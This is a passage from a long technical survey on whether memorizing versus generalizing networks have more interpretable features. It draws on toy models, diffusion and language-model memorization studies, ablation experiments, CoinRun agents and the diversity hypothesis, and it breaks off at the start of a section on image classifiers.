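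Looking for examples has a practical advantage because researchers who have the training data know exactly what the candidates are. Without the data, the polygon would be hard to recognize. The polygons are clearest when the examples have similar lengths and share almost no features, but real images and sentences share many.

The intermediate networks are the hardest to interpret, because neither description fits them. This judgment is based on plots, though, and a third description might still work. If real models resemble these networks, a little more data could make a model harder to interpret even though a lot more would make it easier. Comparing one overfitted model with one that generalizes would not show this.

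### Evidence from larger networks

Chris Olah, a co-author of the original paper, tried the idea on a network with 512 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. Real examples overlap, so Olah changed the measure to look for the direction v in which an example stands out most:

D*ᵢ = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

A few training images scored almost 100 times as high as typical ones, and they tended to look odd. Olah was tempted to call them memorized but considered the evidence far from conclusive.

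Hobbhahn reproduced the result in *More findings on maximal data dimension*, but training barely changed the curve of D* scores, and the ranking of the images stayed much the same. A randomly initialized network hasn't memorized anything, so a high score may show only that an image is unusual, not that the network memorized it. Hobbhahn also warns that stopping the search for v too early produces scores that look meaningful but lead to wrong conclusions.

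The closest test in real models concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first analyzed a two-layer network that removes noise. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images differ enough, training has a solution in which each unit in use stores a scaled copy of one image. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the five faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured statistics of the whole dataset.

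This memorizing network is even easier to interpret than the polygon because it has a unit for every example and so doesn't need superposition. Henighan and colleagues had considered that kind of storage too inefficient for a language model that memorizes text.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same signature in three large image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Memorized images produced a few very large activations, while new images produced activations that were closer in size. A detector that used only the spread of the activations caught 96% of the memorized images in Stable Diffusion while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. For memorized images, the stored image also dominated how the model's output responded to small changes in its input. This is good evidence that the model processes memorized and new images differently, although large activations alone don't show that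 each memorized image has its own unit.

When Zhang and colleagues steered the model by adding a direction for a new style, new images changed gradually as the strength increased, while memorized images changed abruptly past a threshold. Memorization was easy to detect, but it made fine control difficult. They also proved that a network trained on partly duplicated data can store the duplicates individually and generalize on the rest, much like Jermyn's mixed solutions.

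The evidence from language models is less direct. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied how sharply a model's loss changes when its weights are shifted in different directions. They argue that each memorized passage depends sharply on certain directions, but that these differ from passage to passage, so they have little effect on the loss averaged over many texts. When they removed the directions with little average effect from OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, it recited much less memorized text word for word. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, so these directions do more than store passages.

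If a model stored passages as data-point features, each passage would have its own direction. Merullo and colleagues did not isolate any single passage, though, and they think memorization is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed. Reciting a passage also takes several steps. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that circuits that start a recitation can also continue it, while some circuits can only continue one. A single direction per passage would not explain that difference.

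Another indirect test is to count features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a grokking network uses, and found that the number was high during memorization and dropped sharply when the network generalized. Shi and colleagues caution that such counts depend on the autoencoder and differ from the capacities measured in the toy network.

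Larger models also go through an intermediate stage, at least in their outputs. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that as the training set grows, image generators produce fewer memorized images, then start producing "spurious" patterns and more and more images that generalize. Larger generators need more data to make this transition. In language models, Morris and colleagues found that test loss rises as the information in the dataset approaches the model's capacity, then falls quickly once the information exceeds that capacity. In Jermyn's result, by contrast, the change depended on how often each feature had occurred.

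Neither study measured readability. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) comes closer, because it scored a known circuit, the induction heads, in language models trained on partly repeated text. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. At the peak of double descent, with 3% repeated data, test loss was as bad as in a model up to 1.15 times smaller, but the induction score was as low as in a model about 1.47 times smaller. So the circuit that researchers know how to read had weakened more than the model's overall performance.

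## Networks trained on true labels and on scrambled labels

A simple way to force a network to memorize is to scramble its training labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained them again with every label replaced by a random one. A photograph of a frog might now be labeled "truck", which a network could only get right by memorizing it. One network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On new images, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on random ones.

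The same settings worked for both kinds of label, and training on random labels took at most a few times longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. These results were a problem for the theory of the time, which explained good generalization by limits on what a model can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats as a puzzle why a method that can fit almost anything generalizes so well.

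The experiment lets interpretability researchers compare networks that differ only in the labels they were trained on. Scrambling a fraction of the labels gives the cases in between. Zhang and colleagues found that networks fitted every training label at every level of scrambling, while their error on new images rose steadily toward 90%. However, random labels contain more information than true ones, so a network trained on them has more to store. Any internal differences could therefore come from how much the network stores rather than how it stores it.

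### Removing units at random

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested how well both kinds of network withstand the loss of units. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, with labels ranging from all true to scrambled. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and tracked accuracy on the training data. In the two larger networks, a unit is a feature map, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. Accuracy necessarily starts near 100% and ends at chance, so the useful comparison is how fast it falls.

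As Morcos and colleagues zeroed more units, accuracy fell significantly faster in networks trained on scrambled labels than in those trained on true labels, although more scrambling did not always make it fall faster. Zeroing units tests only the directions that line up with single units, so they also added random noise to all units at once in the two smaller networks. The networks trained on scrambled labels were again more fragile.

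A network can fit scrambled labels only by memorizing them, so the result might not apply to ordinary overfitting. To check, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalized best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalized worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with different training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Robustness to ablation could therefore help choose a network that generalizes well without any test data, at least on these simple datasets.

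The paper describes memorizing networks as more "reliant on single directions". The experiment ablated randomly chosen units, so a fast fall in accuracy means that many units matter and few are spare, rather than that the network depends on a few key units. Morcos and colleagues explain this with the argument about short descriptions. They argue that a memorizing network uses more of its capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit a part in use. Ablating a unit in a memorizing network is therefore more likely to have a visible effect, but a researcher who studies the network unit by unit also has more units to explain.

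Spare capacity can make a generalizing network harder to interpret, because it can hide what a unit does. Memorizing networks can have backups too, if they are trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Networks trained this way on scrambled labels tolerated the loss of about as many units as dropout had switched off during training, and then their accuracy collapsed. They may have stored just enough copies of their information to withstand dropout.

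### Do readable units matter?

A unit that responds only to cats is about as readable as a unit can be. Morcos and colleagues measured this property, called class selectivity, as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favorite class and μ_rest is its average activity for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit that treats all classes alike scores 0.

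In networks trained on true labels, a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablating the unit was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in a plain-language summary, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

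These tests removed one unit at a time, so they could miss the importance of redundant cat detectors. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) lists earlier studies that disagree, possibly for this reason. One found that removing many units cumulatively made selectivity appear useful. Another found that removing selective units hurt accuracy on particular classes, while gains on other classes hid the loss in the overall score.

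Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by changing what networks learn in the first place. They trained image classifiers to minimize

L = L_fit − α · S

where L_fit is the usual classification loss and S is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, a network trained on Tiny ImageNet became less selective (0.22 instead of 0.35) and more accurate on test images (53.60% instead of 51.57%). On CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 at no cost, and by a factor of about 20 for a loss of about 2 percentage points. Encouraging selectivity hurt accuracy at every strength they tried. On Tiny ImageNet it eventually brought accuracy down to about 25%.

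The networks might have kept their cat detectors by spreading each one over several units, which the penalty doesn't prevent. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. So the penalty removed much of the selectivity in earlier layers, but in the last two the networks may have moved it from single units to combinations of units.

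This is fairly strong evidence that a classifier can generalize well without units a person would label "cat". It doesn't show that such a network is unreadable, because class selectivity measures only how units respond to the categories in the task. A unit that detects horizontal edges would score low but be easy to name. The results also come from image classifiers of 2018 and 2020.

Recent work on language models supports the point about single units but complicates the one about selectivity. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in a model with 250,880 neurons. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss on the model's written reasoning by 0.000024, less than the 0.0001 change caused by disturbances the size of rounding errors. Adding up the individual effects also failed to predict the effect of removing neurons together.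 For each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum predicted an improvement, but removing the whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes the same problem in clearly readable units. One unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words, but removing its output barely affected the next-word predictions, because many other units carried the same feature. The paper recommends ablating the feature's direction, which removes it from all of them at once.

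Groups of selective units do matter in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that removing the neurons most selective for one language task reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most selective for grammar lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, against 0.97% for random units. The relative gap was much smaller when 5% of units were removed, with drops of 15.17% for selective units and 12.72% for random ones. These findings don't refute the older ones, which concerned selectivity for an image class rather than for a whole kind of task. They suggest that a readable unit is better evidence about the group it belongs to than about its own importance.

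### Where a memorized example is stored

Random damage may hurt memorizing networks so much because each memorized example depends on only a few units. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, using image classifiers trained with 10% of the labels wrong. They reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labeled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network went back to giving nearly all the wrong labels it had memorized, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers must already have held the information, which counts against the common belief at the time that early layers generalize and the last few memorize.

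Maini and colleagues then looked at single channels (another name for feature maps). For each of 1,000 mislabeled and 1,000 clean training images from CIFAR-10, they removed channels one at a time, most important first, until the prediction changed. They chose channels whose removal did little harm to other images. Changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a clean one. The channels were scattered over many layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

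This fits the earlier ablation results. If each memorized image depends on a handful of channels, and different images depend on different ones, then almost any random damage will make the network mislabel some of them. It also means a researcher can tell which channels to examine. But identifying five channels where damage could change a label doesn't explain how the network gets from the pixels of a frog to "truck".

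It is also possible to choose the location in advance. Maini and colleagues kept some channels active for every training image and assigned each image a few extra channels that were active only when that image came up. After training, they switched the extra channels off:

| CIFAR-10 accuracy | All channels on | Extra channels off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mislabeled training images | 99.3% | 3.1% |
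| Clean training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Most of the clean images the network now got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled in the original dataset. The method had grouped these exceptions with the ones introduced deliberately.

In language models, the memorized items are usually passages of text, and the evidence on where they are stored is mixed. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) ranks parameters by their influence on memorization during training. Setting the top 0.002% to zero stopped Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, from reciting the memorized passages tested, with little harm to its predictions on other text. In smaller models, removing a single attention head was enough to stop the recitation.

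Other studies find it harder to separate memorized text from everything else. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that neurons important for one memorized passage are often important for other passages and for general language tasks. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes an attempt to separate memorization during training by letting repeated texts change only one set of neurons and all other texts only another. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even with its memorization neurons intact, and removing them did more harm the longer the model had trained. The paper concludes that neurons shared by all texts are essential. *Reason to Rote* reports that wrong answers a language model has memorized also seem to depend on signals spread over many tokens.

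These results are compatible because breaking a single step is enough to stop a recitation and is easier than finding what the model stored. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) reports a coarse intervention of this kind. Bypassing attention in some of the later layers sharply reduced recitation with little loss in general performance, but that does not mean the passages were stored in those layers.

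### A rule and its exceptions in one network

Most real networks have learned both rules and exceptions, so a researcher needs to know whether the two can be told apart inside one network. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) built a network where this is possible. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to add modulo 97. They used half of all pairs of numbers for training and gave 35% of those pairs random answers. Without weight decay or any similar constraint, the network answered nearly all new pairs correctly and also reproduced nearly all the random answers.

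Because the rule for modular addition uses waves, Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how far its weights concentrate on a few frequencies. If u is a neuron's vector of weights and û is its Fourier transform, the score is

IPR = Σ|ûₖ|⁴ / (Σ|ûₖ|²)²

When the strength is spread evenly over n frequencies, this equals 1/n. The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Removing neurons starting with the lowest scores destroyed the memorized random answers, while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Removing them starting with the highest scores destroyed the network's ability to add new pairs, but it still reproduced the random answers.

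With strong weight decay, nearly all the neurons became periodic. The network was more accurate on new pairs (100%) than on its training data (about 65%), because it gave the true sum even for training pairs with wrong labels. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, had a similar effect on accuracy but kept the memorizing neurons and reduced their output. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy even though only one still contains memorizing neurons.

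This is the most direct comparison so far, since the readable and unreadable neurons are in the same network. But it favors the neurons that learned the rule, because Doshi and colleagues identified the memorizing neurons by their lack of periodic structure and did not work out how they store the wrong answers. Even the periodic neurons produce the sum only when all of them are combined.

A network can also use all of its neurons for both a rule and its exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a task simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input x is a random list of d numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. Otherwise, the label is decided by a coin flip and represents an isolated fact. A good model must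 apply the rule to new inputs and recall the facts.

A model that only takes a weighted sum can't do both. The closer its weights are to the rule, the closer it gets to answering half the facts wrong. A kernel method has more room. It predicts by a weighted vote of all the training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to the new input. A simple version of this similarity is

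K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where ρ is about 1 when the two inputs are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. With 10,000 numbers per input, two unrelated inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.01 in size, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The second term is therefore negligible unless the model meets an input it has already seen, and it can store facts without disturbing the rule. The first term carries the rule.

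The balance between the terms decides how well this works. For models trained on squared error, Farné and colleagues derived a best ratio:

a/b = 1 / (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

With 10% facts, a should be about 1.06 times b, and with 20% facts, about 0.69 times b. At these ratios, the model recalls every fact and still applies the rule as well as this method can.

This kernel method is equivalent to an extremely wide network whose first layer has fixed random weights. All the hidden units share one activation function. The linear part of that function supplies the first term and the rest supplies the second, so every unit contributes to both the rule and the facts. The units therefore can't be sorted into one group for the rule and another for the facts, as they can in the modular-addition network.

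Farné and colleagues also tried the task on photographs. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. They trained a four-layer network, froze everything but its last step and refitted that step with different amounts of regularization. The version that did best on new cats and dogs still recalled every car's label. With a random, untrained first layer, the best version failed to recall many of them. Training had made both kinds of information available to the last step, but the experiment doesn't show where in the network either kind is located.

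Looking at directions instead of units may help here. Merullo and colleagues also applied their method, which splits weights into directions by how sharply the average loss changes, to an image transformer with 86 million parameters. They had trained it on ImageNet with 10% random labels. In the last layer, the sharpest tenth of the directions responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones. A standard way of splitting the same weights, which ignores the loss, showed no such difference, so a researcher's ability to distinguish the rule from the exceptions in this network depends on the choice of directions.

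## CoinRun: game-playing agents trained on few or many levels

Scrambled labels force a network to memorize, but a network can also overfit correct data if the examples are too few or too alike. In the video game CoinRun, researchers can choose how many levels an agent trains on, because a program generates as many as they want. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged how readable each agent's features were. They found few readable features in agents trained on a few hundred levels and many in agents trained on tens of thousands.

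### The game and the agents

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end. Touching any of the enemies, buzzsaws or lava pits in between ends the attempt. The level generator varies the number, length and height of a level's sections and how often obstacles appear, but the objects look much the same from level to level.

Agents learn the game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a reward, and the only reward here is for reaching the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how much such agents overfit. After training on 100 levels, their better network completed 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. It completed 96% of new levels after training on 4,000, and 98% after training on an unlimited supply. Even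 after training on 16,000 levels, a smaller network did slightly worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. An attempt lasts about 100 time steps on average, according to OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, so an agent trained on 100 levels for 256 million steps plays each level about 25,000 times.

Hilton and colleagues used a network with five convolutional layers. It receives one 64 × 64 image of the game at a time and has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions. The value function estimates the future reward, multiplied by 0.999 for each time step until it arrives. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the correct value is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, of the full reward.

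### From activations to eight features

The researchers concentrated on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. They first estimated how much each activation in that layer contributes to the value function, a technique called attribution. The simplest estimate multiplies the activation by the slope of the output at that point, but the slope may change as the activation grows. Suppose the output is a² and a is 3. The slope is 6, so the estimate is 18, although raising a from 0 to 3 adds only 9 to the output. Integrated gradients, the method they chose, averages the slope along the way from zero:

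attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here x is the image, A(x) contains the layer's activations, F is the rest of the network up to the value output, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the example the average slope is 3, which gives the correct contribution of 9. The attributions for an image add up to its value minus the value the network would give if the whole layer were zero. An activation with positive attribution raises the agent's estimated chance of success, and one with negative attribution lowers it.

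The next step reduces the 32 channels to eight features. Hilton and colleagues calculated attributions for a few thousand game images and put them in a matrix M, with a row for every position in every image and a column for every channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices:

M ≈ WH

H has eight rows, each a mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each mixture at each position. Neither matrix can contain negative numbers, so the researchers first separated the positive attributions from the negative ones. Most of the resulting mixtures were close to a single channel. A person names each of these features by looking at the patches of game images that activate it most. In the main agent, one feature responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

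These features helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. At one point the agent's estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Patches show what a feature responds to, but not whether the agent uses it. Hilton and colleagues tested this by editing the main agent's weights. If v is the direction of a feature, the matrix

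P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built P into the weights of the following layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature, and tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels:

| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
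| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is good causal evidence, because removing the feature that a person had labeled "buzzsaw" made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on anything else. The second edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

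But the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. With invisible buzzsaws, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so removing the feature had only about two-fifths of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised this to around half, and going further damaged the agent's other abilities. The agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the eight features don't capture.

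### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found the third layer much easier to interpret than the others. Its features identify objects and their locations, and the level generator varies how objects are arranged. The earlier layers seemed to rely mostly on memorized combinations of colors, and the game has only a few visual patterns to tell apart. The later layers mixed combinations of objects in ways that were hard to decipher, and the game's overall rules are few and never change.

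From this they formed the diversity hypothesis. It predicts that a network will usually develop readable features at one level, such as that of colors, objects or overall rules, if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do.

The "only if" half depends on generalization. They expect a person to understand a feature only if it is fairly general, and training on a narrow set of situations doesn't favor general features over overfitted ones that work just as well. They hold the "if" half less strictly, because diverse data can't guarantee readable features. A feature must also be useful for the task. They still expect the "if" half to hold very often in practice, because a lack of diversity is usually what limits generalization.

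### Seven sizes of training set

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues chose seven numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then independently rated each agent's eight features without knowing how many levels it had trained on. They considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its attribution made sense. Each row of the table combines four ratings, one from each researcher for each of the two agents.

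| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Average of the four ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so the differences appear only on new ones. Readability clearly rises overall with the number of training levels, most of all between 1,000 and 10,000. But it doesn't always rise with performance on unseen levels. From 100 to 1,000 training levels, agents completed about 11 percentage points more of the unseen levels without becoming any more readable. From 3,000 to 10,000, they completed about 7 points more, and their average readability rating doubled.

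The apparent drop at the start depends on a single rating. For one of the 100-level agents, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. Without the higher figure, the average at 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%, and readability would rise slightly from the start. Because the two raters could disagree that much about the same agent, small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between 14% and 84% is too large for such disagreement to explain.

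Hilton and colleagues describe two other flaws. The raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the value function rises more smoothly in agents trained on few levels. The raters also found the work tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which favors the result they expected. Hilton and colleagues call the numbers mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

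The number of levels also affects both the diversity of the training data and how well the agent generalizes, and either could make features readable. These effects could be separated by studying agents that generalize better without training on more levels. Cobbe and colleagues kept the training set at 500 levels and improved performance on new ones with dropout, penalties on large weights, random patches over parts of the image, and random actions. If agents trained like this had readable features, generalization would matter more than diversity. Hilton and colleagues list the relationship between the two as an open question.

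### The agent that counts down

One of the agents trained on 100 levels shows why the ratings were low. Its value function rises smoothly during a level, and its features respond to background objects that have no effect on the game. Hilton and colleagues think it memorized how many time steps remain until the end of each level. That would explain the smooth rise, because an agent that knows it will reach the coin in t steps should give a value of 0.999ᵗ, which is 0.74 with 300 steps left, 0.82 with 200 and 0.90 with 100. Background objects would be useful landmarks for tracking the time left, because a given object in a memorized level is always the same distance from the coin.

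If this is right, the overfitted agent is partly interpretable, because it recognizes where it is and has memorized how long the rest takes. Similarly, the toy network that stored training examples as a polygon looked disordered only to someone searching for general features. The rating method would miss such an explanation, since the researchers marked features down for attributing value to background objects. A feature that reliably detected one landmark could score badly for being useless on other levels, so the ratings partly measure overfitting itself. The countdown interpretation is also less certain than that of the buzzsaw feature, because Hilton and colleagues report no edit that tests it.

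### Features that appear in one layer and with one method

The high ratings also depended on how the researchers built and examined the network. They had modified a larger design to make it easier to interpret. The most important change was cutting the convolutional layers from twelve to five, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later project on another game, also used a five-layer version to leave less to analyze.

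Gradient-based feature visualization, a standard method for image classifiers, failed even on the main agent. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron responds strongly. In image classifiers this often produces recognizable patterns, but beyond the first layer of the CoinRun agent it produced only clouds of color. Hilton and colleagues tried several variants of the method, retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated characters and objects, and added noise to the images, but none of these changes helped.

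They attribute this to how little vision CoinRun requires. An agent can identify objects from small groups of pixels, and such shortcuts behave unpredictably on images unlike those in the game. They suggest that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires, since more varied pictures don't help if the same kind of shortcut still works. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because any failure can be blamed on the wrong kind of diversity.

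### A coin feature in an agent that runs past coins

The coin is at the right end of every ordinary level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then put the coin somewhere else. The agents avoided the obstacles as skillfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same when the researchers tested it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, hardly more than the 55.50% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random.

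So an agent can complete 99% of new levels, have a feature that a person would label "coin", and still not pursue coins. Hilton and colleagues had noticed that attribution needs care because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and nothing in training would distinguish the two.

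Langosco and colleagues compared the value function on 950 images with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although its value function was highest just before it. The policy had learned to go right, while the value function had learned to associate the wall with high value. This difference matters for the eight features because Hilton and colleagues found them through their effect on the value function, whereas the agent chooses its actions with the policy.

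Whether these agents generalize depends on which new levels they are tested on. The 100,000 training levels varied the layout but always put the coin at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. These results agree with the idea that diversity has to be of the right kind, but the experiments measured only the agents' behavior, so they don't establish that the added variety made the agents' features easier to interpret.

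### Robot arms and reward predictors

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) tested visual diversity separately in robotics. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, they trained simulated robot arms to reach a red ball. For half of the agents, they changed the colors and textures of everything except the ball at every time step. These agents were usually much more robust. When a red cube appeared as a distraction, for example, one type of arm with position sensors reached the ball 97% of the time, compared with 26% without the varied training.

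Some parts of the robust agents were also easier to interpret. Their first-layer filters looked more like edge detectors, and many second-layer filters resembled the red ball. Gradient-based visualization therefore worked better here than in CoinRun, at least in the early layers. For the agents' final outputs, it produced largely uninterpretable images with or without varied training. Varied training also made the agents rely more on memory. When Dai and colleagues froze the memory of agents controlling one type of arm without position sensors, the success rate fell from 98% to 66% with varied training, but only from 100% to 99% without it. Explaining the robust agents therefore requires explaining what they retain from earlier images as well as how they process the current one.

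Other methods have had mixed results on game-playing agents. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to an agent trained on a simple task and found some readable features and many that never became active. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites Hilton and colleagues' observation that methods developed for image models often fail on such agents.

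The clearest negative result comes from CoinRun. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the reward from two successive images. The reward is 10 when the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The training data came from nearly 10,000 playthroughs. The two main networks had average squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on held-out data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the mean.

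Filan could not work out how the networks predicted reward. Gradient-based visualization produced shapes that turned from pink to cyan, and one network predicted an average reward of 700 for them. Linear probes recovered the distance between the character and the coin only roughly. In the best layer, they halved the error of guessing the average distance, but only for images where the coin was close enough to be visible. When Filan edited images so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, both networks predicted almost no reward. Both predicted large rewards for random noise. The network with the lower test error did worse on noise, predicting an average of 40 or 70 depending on the setup, while the other predicted 7 or 10.

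These networks show that a network can have low error on held-out data without being readable. They are weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis, because Filan didn't vary the number of levels or use the attribution method that had worked for Hilton and colleagues. Predicting the reward is also easier than playing, because a network can do it by recognizing one kind of scene at the end of a level, without detecting the buzzsaws and enemies that a player must avoid.

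## Image models: do broader training and higher accuracy make features clearer?

Some newer image models train on hundreds of millions of varied pictures instead of one million and make far fewer mistakes than older models, but two large experiments with human participants found that their features are no clearer. This is evidence against the idea that diverse training or good generalization produces readable features. The CoinRun agents did become easier to interpret when they trained on more levels, but that was a smaller test, because they were small networks that only had to recognize a few objects.

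### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, expected better models to become clearer, at least for a while. Olah used to draw this expectation as a curve, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019):

| Strength of the model | Readability | Olah's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very simple, such as linear regression | High | Each coefficient is easy to understand |
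| Somewhat stronger | Low | The model lacks the capacity for the concepts it needs and relies on confused ones |
| Up to about human level | Rising | The concepts become crisp and resemble human ones |
| Beyond human level | Falling | The concepts are still crisp but increasingly alien |

Olah's evidence for the rising part was his experience with image classifiers. InceptionV1, for example, seemed easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and less accurate network.

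Hubinger called the post an interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah confirmed in the comments that it was fairly accurate. Olah expected the final decline to be gradual, with concepts that take more and more effort to understand but are extremely useful to anyone who masters them. Hubinger suspected that the decline might disappear if AI systems helped people.

The curve is a conjecture presented without measurements. Daniel Filan, who later studied the CoinRun reward predictors, doubted the evidence in a review of the post. He wrote that strong classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. Images optimized to activate a single neuron can look bizarre, which suggests that people don't really know what the neuron represents. Filan also noted that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network's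 connections, as neuroscientists find with human brains.

### Nine classifiers and a matching task

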